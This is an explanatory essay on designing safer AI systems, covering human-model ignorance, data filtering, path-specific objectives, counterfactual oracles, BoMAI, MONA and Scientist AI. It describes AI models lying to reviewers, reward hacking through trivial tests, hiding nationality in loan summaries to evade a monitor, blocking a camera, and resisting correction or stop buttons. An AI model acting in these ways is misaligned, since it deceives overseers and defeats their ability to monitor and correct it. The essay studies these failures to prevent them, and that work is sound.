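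A large search therefore seems acceptable when an exact checker judges the output, people have checked the question, and the agents can do little besides produce candidates. The agents should be unable to alter the checker, and should have no open internet connection unless the task needs one. Developers also have to consider how the results are used afterwards, because if they train the next model on the successful attempts, some of the search becomes part of a network that will also write emails and handle money.

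In many jobs, a large search is safe for some parts but not others. If a machine can check a proof that a corrected program never lets a boiler overheat, the company can safely let its assistant try a million corrections inside a sealed computer. For the email asking the reviewer to approve the report, the company could limit the assistant to three or four drafts from a model trained on honest human emails. The email might be a little less persuasive than the best of a million, but an honest report hardly needs the extra persuasion.

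## Can a system be useful without an accurate model of people?

An assistant that can't predict how its reviewer will react gains little from drafting a million candidate emails. It can still benefit from searching through a million possible boiler repairs, because choosing among them requires only a good model of boilers. Several researchers have proposed AI systems with strong search and accurate knowledge of physical things but little knowledge of people.

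A crude model of people isn't enough to make a system safe. The assistant that expected reviewers to believe whatever they read lied at once. Ignorance would prevent the lie only if the assistant couldn't predict that changing the reviewer's beliefs leads to approval. The models trained on users' ratings learned by trial and error which messages win approval, so the assistant must also be unable to learn this way. Developers can try to keep this knowledge out of the system, or leave it in and stop the planner from using it.

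### Leaving the knowledge out

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes an AI that models minds only in ways its developers have approved. "Genie" is Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out a series of limited commands. Such an AI could be very good at working with materials and machines while using only simple models of humans and other AIs. In one design, the AI detects when a problem starts to involve a mind and switches to an approved model. In another, the developers build the AI from algorithms they understand and never give it much ability to predict people.

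The first design needs a very good detector, because people affect so many other things. For example, the temperature of a boiler depends partly on who operates it. Developers could approve each new subject by hand, but if the AI raised one every second, they would have to make 86,400 decisions a day.

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that an AI's ignorance of people makes its work easier to check. Its example is an AI that designs a city's transit system, which people judge before anyone builds it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of the AI's designs are good. If the AI knows about transport but not about its judges, perhaps 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones look good to them. Then 90% of the designs they accept are good. If the AI has also learned what impresses the judges, 80% of the bad designs might look good to them even though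 they are just as careful, and then only 53% of the designs they accept are good.

An AI without an accurate model of people can still produce designs that fool its developers. If developers keep rejecting designs that look bad and adjusting the AI, they are themselves selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this a weaker pressure than the AI's own search, which seems right because a team might try dozens of versions of an AI while the AI compares millions of designs.

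They also expect programming errors to do less harm when an AI has no detailed model of what people want. A mistake that reverses the objective of a puzzle-solving AI makes it fail to solve puzzles, but if the objective is a detailed model of what people want, the same mistake turns it into a detailed description of what they would hate, which the AI then pursues.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes "STEM AI", which developers would train only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also inspect its internal workings to make sure it isn't considering anything else. Hubinger doubts that this is enough, because the best possible STEM AI would probably still have reasons to gain power at people's expense, and an AI that considers only STEM problems might build another AI that considers other things too.

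Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposes a way to separate the ability to learn from what a system has learned:

1. Take an AI that is good at improving AI software, and have it write the smallest program that can still learn well.
2. Teach copies of this program one subject each, and keep a record of everything they receive.
3. Return each copy to a saved state after every job, so it doesn't accumulate information about its users.

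The first step works because facts take up space and people can teach them again later. A program that is good at learning languages doesn't need to contain any vocabulary, and it can't work out English words from general principles.

Drexler then combines the specialists into systems. In an engineering system, one program talks to the customer and another turns the request into a formal description of the physical task. The programs that search for designs receive only this description. Even without building the smallest possible learner, a company could copy this part of the proposal by giving a repair program the boiler's measurements but not the reviewer's emails. The program that talks to people still needs a model of them, so it must be limited in other ways. Drexler also warns that combining safe specialists can produce a dangerous system, and that it can be very hard to judge what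 a system might infer from everyday facts.

### Planning as if a mind could not change

A system can also keep an accurate model of people but choose its plans with an edited copy. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, calls this counterfactual planning. If *M* is the accurate model and *M*′ the edited one, the system finds the plan *a* with the highest *U*(*M*′(*a*)) and carries it out in the real world.

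In Holtman's example, an AI makes paperclips, and people can correct its objective through a terminal. The AI can earn 10 points now by making paperclips, or earn nothing now and use the terminal to install an objective that gives it 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points at the next step. An ordinary planner would fight people for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. In the edited model, today's objective scores every future step, whatever anyone enters later. Tampering then gains nothing and loses the AI 10 points, so it makes paperclips. People can still correct the objective, and the AI then plans with the new one.

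This removes only the direct reason to tamper. Holtman points out that an AI with an accurate model of people may predict that threatening them would get it more paperclips, and that the threat would work better if the AI first blocked access to its stop button.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give a more general method. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Their example is a person's political beliefs. Let *z*(*a*) be the delicate part after plan *a*, and *s*(*a*) everything else. An ordinary planner scores

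> *U*(*s*(*a*), *z*(*a*))

while a path-specific objective scores

> *U*(*s*(*a*), *z*(*d*))

where *d* is a default action, such as sending the reviewer nothing. The plan gets credit for its effects on the score, except those that pass through the delicate part.

For the safety report, the delicate part is the reviewer's opinion of the company's figures. Suppose a doubtful reviewer repeats the tests, a confident one signs after a quick look, and this reviewer starts out doubtful. The numbers in this example are again invented.

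| Plan | Opinion it produces | Ordinary score | Score with the opinion held at "doubtful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the faults | Doubtful | 80% | 80% |
| Submit now and describe the faults plainly | Doubtful | 20% | 20% |
| Submit now and lie about a colleague's check | Confident | 95% | 20% |
| Fix the faults and also lie | Confident | 97% | 79% |

The ordinary assistant fixes the faults and also lies to the reviewer. When the reviewer's opinion is held fixed, lying only takes time away from the repairs, so the assistant fixes the faults without lying, even if it knows the reviewer would believe the lie.

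This also removes the assistant's reason to persuade honestly, since a truthful email explaining the repair would work by changing the reviewer's opinion. If the designers hold only the reviewer's trust fixed, the assistant may still move the worst result to an appendix to change what the reviewer notices. If they hold all the reviewer's beliefs fixed, and approval depends on nothing else, every plan scores the same and the assistant has no reason to fix the faults. The method works here only because the repeated tests allow repairs to lead to approval without persuasion.

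The assistant can also take advantage of a mistake it didn't cause. If the reviewer is already confident, submitting the faulty boiler scores 95% and repairing it first might score 98%, so even a small risk of missing the deadline could outweigh the benefit of the repair. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short one earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent that treats the person's position as fixed takes the long route, but if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short one.

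They also tested the method on a simulated recommender system, treating users' preferences as delicate. Preferences drifted more slowly than with ordinary training, and the recommendations were about as accurate. The preferences still drifted because these simulated users came to like whatever the system showed them, and even random recommendations had some effect. The method removes the incentive to manipulate people but does not prevent accidental harm, so it is safe only if such harm is unlikely.

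It can also require a better model of people. Beyond a single step, experiments can't fully show what the reviewer would have thought if the assistant had acted differently, so the designers need a simulation or further assumptions. Treating the reviewer's opinion as fixed at its present value is easier but less accurate over long periods. For the safety report, the designers could use a rough substitute and train the assistant on the verdicts of a second reviewer, who tests the boiler and never sees the assistant's messages.

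An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, but its answers can still change the world. For example, if people ask whether a bank will fail, the answer "yes" may cause a panic that makes it fail. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody will read the answer. Its answers are occasionally hidden from everyone, and it is scored for accuracy only on those occasions. If one answer in 100 is hidden, the oracle's expected score is 0.01 times its accuracy when nobody reads the answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. The paper also proposes an oracle that can transmit only a small amount of information.

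*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) shows that a plain predictor can work the same way without an objective. Comparing its forecasts for when someone reads its answer and when no one does also indicates how much the answer could influence events. But if people consult a second oracle whenever the first one's answer is hidden, the first is no longer predicting a world without oracles. *Problems with counterfactual oracles* also casts doubt on whether adding this feature to other kinds of AI would make them less manipulative.

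### Filtering the training data

The best evidence on keeping knowledge out of language models comes from experiments that remove a subject from their training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that might be relevant to weapons, training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder version had a small language model reread the flagged documents in the final stage and restore the harmless ones.

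The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject when they weren't given a list of possible answers. They showed no loss of unrelated abilities. When researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training them further on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

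But the filtered models did well when a question came with a passage that contained the answer. A second safeguard prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. The models were also fairly weak, and the main tests covered factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a plan.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with 1/7,000 of the training compute. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models. The token-filtered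 models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on other subjects.

The filtered models still learned to refuse medical questions, and did so better than an unfiltered model. This is encouraging for a system like the behaviorist genie, because a system may not need to understand a subject in detail to recognise it and hand the question to a person.

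None of these researchers filtered out human psychology, and developers apparently don't either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists duplicates, sexual content and personal data among the things the developers of a recent language model removed.

Some of the results would probably carry over. Studies of how auditors detect fraud, manuals of persuasion and descriptions of how AI companies monitor their models are specialised and easy to recognise, much like the biology. A filter might remove most of them while losing little else. The everyday knowledge that people trust their colleagues and dislike admitting mistakes would be much harder to remove, because novels, emails and product reviews are full of it. Models can also learn from small traces that a filter leaves behind. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from sentences quoted in English documents.

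Filtering out examples of lying probably wouldn't stop a model from lying either. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering toxic text has sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

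### What ignorance costs

Even perfect filtering wouldn't keep the assistant ignorant of people for long, because it can read the company's email. The colleague's Thursday afternoon flight may be in a shared calendar, and old messages show what this reviewer checks. A system without email can still infer something about people from its work. A boiler's controls, for example, suggest how tall its operators are and which mistakes its makers expect them to make. Kumar and Garrabrant note that abstract puzzles also contain some information about the people who set them.

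A system without any model of people can't work out what they want or what would hurt them, so someone has to specify the request completely, and people usually leave things out. If asked for a boiler that never overheats, the system might design one that never gets hot. Showing it which designs people reject would help, but would also teach it about people.

A commenter on the Arbital page thinks developers are unlikely to accept such a large loss of usefulness for safety. The commenter adds that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people, something is already deeply wrong with it. This second point resembles Carlsmith's worry about relying on an AI to overlook plans it would prefer. It is a good reason not to trust a system with a bad objective merely because it lacks information about people, but it doesn't justify giving a repair program the reviewer's emails if the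 program doesn't need them.

The loss depends on the task.

| Task | What people have to supply | Cost of leaving out people |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a formal theorem | The statement | Almost none |
| Predict how a protein folds | Its sequence | Almost none |
| Design an aircraft part | Loads, materials and safety limits | Small if the specification is complete |
| Design a city's transit system | Forecasts of where people will travel and what they will pay | Large, unless other people make the forecasts |
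| Negotiate a contract or teach a child | Almost everything that matters | Prohibitive |

Lacking an accurate model of people therefore limits a system's usefulness least where people can state the problem formally and check the result by calculation or physical tests. Such tasks can be extremely valuable. Hubinger gives protein folding and nanotechnology as examples, and suggests that systems limited to science could help cure major diseases.

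AI systems with no model of people could also make the world more dangerous. Hubinger points out that such a system can't help align other AIs with human wishes, which Yudkowsky also thought would require modelling human psychology in great detail. But it could still speed up the development of technology for building more powerful AI. A company that uses one to design better computer chips might end up with a much stronger general AI and no better idea of how to make it safe.

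## Can the objective be narrowed without losing usefulness?

An AI that understands people well has less reason to use that knowledge against them if its objective covers only a short period. If the safety-report assistant's objective covers only Friday's approval, the assistant has no reason to prepare for later reports. It still gains from a lie that wins approval on Friday, so developers need another safeguard against such lies.

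### Bounded tasks

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes building advanced AI as a collection of services. Each service does one job, such as translating a document or designing a bracket, with a fixed budget and a deadline. Together the services could do what people want from a general AI, including developing new services, without any of them having a long-term aim. Drexler also argues that strong optimisation can make such systems safer, because optimising a service for speed and low cost favours using fewer resources.

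For the safety report, one service could list the faults, another could propose repairs and a third could write the summary. Suppose the repair service has an hour and $20 of computing. The spending limit only restricts its options, but the deadline narrows its objective if the service places no value on anything that happens after the hour ends. Its score on the objective also needs to stop rising once the boiler passes its tests.

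Narrowing the objective works best when someone can say in advance what counts as finished. "Make this design pass these tests" is a bounded task, but "keep our boilers safe" isn't, and much of a manager's work is turning the second kind of request into the first.

### One episode in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent designed to gain nothing from power over the outside world. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, types replies and gives it rewards. BoMAI plans only for the current episode's reward. Opening the door ends the episode, so by the time the operator leaves and BoMAI can affect the outside world, it has already received all of that reward. Money or computers outside the room therefore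 can't increase its reward, even if it knows how to get them.

BoMAI learns by comparing a huge set of world models with its experience. A human mentor chooses its actions in some episodes, and does so more often when BoMAI expects to learn more from the mentor. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of handing an episode to the mentor falls to zero, and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do much better than the mentor, for example by proposing groundbreaking cancer research. But the proof requires the set of models to include the true one, which makes the algorithm far too demanding for any real computer. The safety result also holds only in the long run, because BoMAI may start with a false world model in which events outside the room affect its reward.

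The operator is inside the room, so BoMAI can still gain reward by deceiving the operator. Its reward for a cancer treatment depends on whether the treatment convinces the operator, not on whether it works, because patients recover long after the last reward. The room also limits usefulness, since BoMAI can't test a boiler or telephone a supplier.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

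Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method for agents that have to act in the world. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action according to its own reward and the rewards that follow it:

> reward now + *g* × (next reward) + *g*² × (the reward after that) + …

where *g* is the discount factor. MONA drops the later rewards and adds an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be in the future:

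> reward now + approval now

The overseer can be a person or another AI, and must judge the action without seeing its outcome. An agent can still learn to take a step that brings a benefit a year later, as long as the overseer can see why to expect that benefit.

Suppose the assistant drafts the checklist the reviewer will use before preparing the report. The ratings here are invented, and *g* is 1.

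| Checklist | Overseer's rating of it | Later score for the report | What ordinary training rewards | What MONA rewards at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Too easy | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The overseer hasn't noticed that one checklist is too easy. Ordinary training still teaches the assistant to write the easy one. MONA gives the assistant no reason to do so, but it also gives no reason to write the thorough one unless the overseer values thoroughness.

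The easy checklist is an example of multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes at least two steps that together earn a high score in an unwanted way. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every state and reward until the end of the task. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action and the reward and approval it gets for that action, so it can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

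### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but ignored whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every test had the same answer, so that a bad program could pass. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on tests it hadn't written. MONA produced a lower measured score and better programs.

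The second environment tested for hidden reasoning. The model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an otherwise identical English teacher, it wrote of "very little disposable income".

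To confirm that nationality caused the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. MONA scored about as well as a model can without using nationality. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid its use of nationality. They suspect that it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, so the monitor may not have caused the concealment.

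The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in. Each box earns 1 point and each step costs 0.01. If the agent pushes in one box in 10 steps, it earns 0.9 points. If it blocks the camera first and pushes in two boxes over 30 steps, it earns 1.7. Agents trained with a long horizon learned to block the camera, but the fully short-sighted MONA agent didn't. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with very noisy approval, it did the task well at some horizons without cheating.

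These results are good evidence that the mechanism works as intended. They are weaker evidence that it would work for long office jobs, because both language-model tasks had only two steps and the researchers designed all three environments to reward cheating. A fourth environment, in which two agents could collude over a series of auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training didn't produce lasting collusion either.

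MONA's main drawback is that agents don't learn excellent plans whose merit the overseer can't see in advance. AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA can still beat imitation. If the approval for an action equals the score an expert would get by continuing from there, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems, whose cheating they thought developers could usually detect and correct.

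### What approval brings back

MONA deliberately restores the long horizon it removed, through an overseer who has long-term aims and rewards steps for their future usefulness. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the agent then serves those aims only through steps that make sense to the overseer.

That reply depends on how the overseer forms its judgment. The safest method is to ask whether a step would help if the overseer had to finish the job, but this rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out. In the main experiments with language models, the overseer judged each step without seeing what the agent did next. A prediction market would draw on more information, but its traders might notice that a loan summary secretly reveals nationality and, without telling anyone, bet that the summary will succeed. If the overseer waits for the real result before judging, MONA becomes ordinary training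 again.

The researchers tested one of these risks in the loan task. They had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the result as approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because the frozen copy responded to that tone.

MONA keeps results out of the overseer's approval, but it can't prevent the agent from deceiving the overseer in a single step. Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for one answer at a time, and the models still learned to win approval for wrong answers. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately and combining MONA with better ways of judging.

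In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect approval in the third environment with approval from trained classifiers. The table compares the best run using these classifiers with the original researchers' data.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

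Heath blames the last result on too little training, which is plausible because that run had 1,536 training steps and the original had about a million. But an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so the 0% isn't very reassuring. The classifiers had also learned from examples of intended behaviour and of cheating, whereas MONA is most useful when nobody knows what the cheating will look like.

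### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

Developers could also build a system with no objective in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* mentions short planning horizons as one way to make agents safer, but its main proposal is Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts without trying to bring anything about. In the formula, Scientist AI supplies *M*, while people or other programs supply the candidate plans and *U*. It could help scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help researchers build more capable AI safely.

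*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed design. Before training, a program rewrites most statements in the data as reports that someone made them. "I must not be shut down" becomes "this author wrote that they must not be shut down", so the predictor has to explain the statement and has no reason to imitate it. Training then rewards agreement with a fixed set of data. Under this design, developers must never select a predictor for the effects of its answers, including the accuracy of its forecasts after release. Otherwise they might favour one that makes its forecasts come true, for example by telling the reviewer that the report is hopeless.

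The predictor can also serve as a guardrail by comparing the odds of harm if an agent acts with the odds if it doesn't. If sending an email raises the chance of an injury from 1% to 10%, the odds rise elevenfold, so a guardrail that lets the odds at most double would block the email. *AI Safety (2026)* gives a similar example in which an agent proposes to install a software patch.

Scientist AI is still a research project. In 2025, Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists. Canada and Germany have since committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, according to LawZero (2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 and its first job will be to monitor other companies' AI systems.

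A predictor could be very useful for research and forecasting, but someone else has to act on its answers. If a company builds an agent around it, the guardrail limits the agent's actions, but the agent's objective can still be as broad as the company likes.

### Chains of short tasks

A program could ask the assistant each morning what to do that day to double the company's profits within five years. Each task would end by the evening, but the series of tasks would have a five-year objective. Carlsmith notes that his conditions for dangerous agents apply to a whole system even if its parts are modular.

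Drexler's services can form such a chain, and so can a series of BoMAI's episodes if an operator carries the answers from one to the next. The danger depends largely on what chooses the next task. If a human manager reads each result and sets the next task, humans still do the long-term planning. If another AI chooses the tasks and developers reward it for five-year profits, that AI has the long horizon and uses the services as tools. MONA would replace that reward with a person's approval of each choice. Bengio and colleagues' argument does not cover the safety of agents built on their predictor.

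Human approval takes more time overall as the steps between checks get shorter. Suppose a year's work takes 2,000 hours and each check takes five minutes. Checking every hour of work takes 167 hours, or about four working weeks. Checking every ten minutes takes 1,000 hours, which is half the working year. Having another AI do most of the checks saves human time, but then safety depends on that AI's judgment.

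### Wider objectives than developers intended

Even if developers give a system a narrow objective, training may leave it with a wider one. Carlsmith suggests that a model could come to interpret "harmlessness" as reducing harm even in the distant future. Something similar seems to have happened with the models that were asked to judge one transcript but returned false labels to influence how future models would behave. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, says that AI agents in the incidents of 2026 coordinated toward goals that nobody had specified. An unintended goal can be short-term, though, so those incidents don't show that agents acquire long horizons by accident.

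Short-sighted training might not remove a long-term aim. An assistant that wanted the company to depend on it for years could earn trust by taking steps that the overseer approves of, and MONA would reward it as much as one that cares only about the current step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates, and that a model might cheat for other reasons. BoMAI avoids the problem in theory because its algorithm plans directly for the objective its designers wrote. A neural network trained to approximate BoMAI might not avoid it, and a bounded service built by training a network has the same weakness.

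Bengio and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that dangerous predictors are rare. They consider harms that would require the predictor to understate danger many times in a coordinated way. Write *R* for the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others, and *C* for the most that training can multiply that share. Then

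> chance of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

The argument is convincing for unrelated errors. If a harmful plan needs 20 false safety judgments and each occurs by chance one time in ten, all 20 will occur together once in 10²⁰ cases. But a single hidden goal could produce all 20. Bengio and colleagues reply that the resulting pattern of errors would still be rare among predictors that are equally accurate overall. This could be right, but the theorem needs *R* and *C* to be small, and nobody has measured either for a real network. The paper also doesn't yet have a complete method for rewriting the training data, and its guarantee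 doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse.

### Long projects and the law

Companies may not want narrow agents, but Carlsmith thinks many useful tasks are too short to make large-scale resource acquisition worthwhile, even for a very capable agent. He makes exceptions for tasks such as managing a retirement portfolio, but expects that people could get a great deal of useful intellectual work from AI systems with short horizons.

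In 2026, agents can do jobs much longer than a ten-minute coding task, as OpenAI's 88-hour run on the Navier–Stokes equations showed. But a long job can still have a narrow objective, so this doesn't refute Carlsmith. The Navier–Stokes agents had to solve a mathematical problem, and the task didn't require them to care what happened afterwards.

Time limits are less reassuring when thousands of agents work in parallel, because a deadline too short for a person to acquire a data centre might give the agents plenty of time.

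For projects that last years, a company can have people do the long-term planning or approve each step. Both take time and may rule out the best plans. If a competitor instead trains agents directly on long-term profit and earns more, other companies will have a reason to copy it.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues argue that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They are most worried about agents that plan over long periods far better than people can. If such an agent maximises its reward and people might someday withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to take control away from them. Testing may not reveal this, because a capable agent could recognise the test and behave well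 until it ends.

Such a law would leave companies free to build short-term agents and predictors, and would remove the competitive advantage of long-term agents wherever governments enforced the law. It would be easiest to enforce for agents whose training code contains an explicit horizon, such as an episode length or a discount factor, because an inspector could read it. A company could still assemble a five-year planner from one-hour tasks, so the law would have to cover the whole system, including whatever assigns the tasks. Inspecting the code also wouldn't reveal a long-term aim that a model had acquired by accident. Regulators would need to test the model to find one, and Cohen, Kolt and colleagues expect the most dangerous agents to pass such tests.
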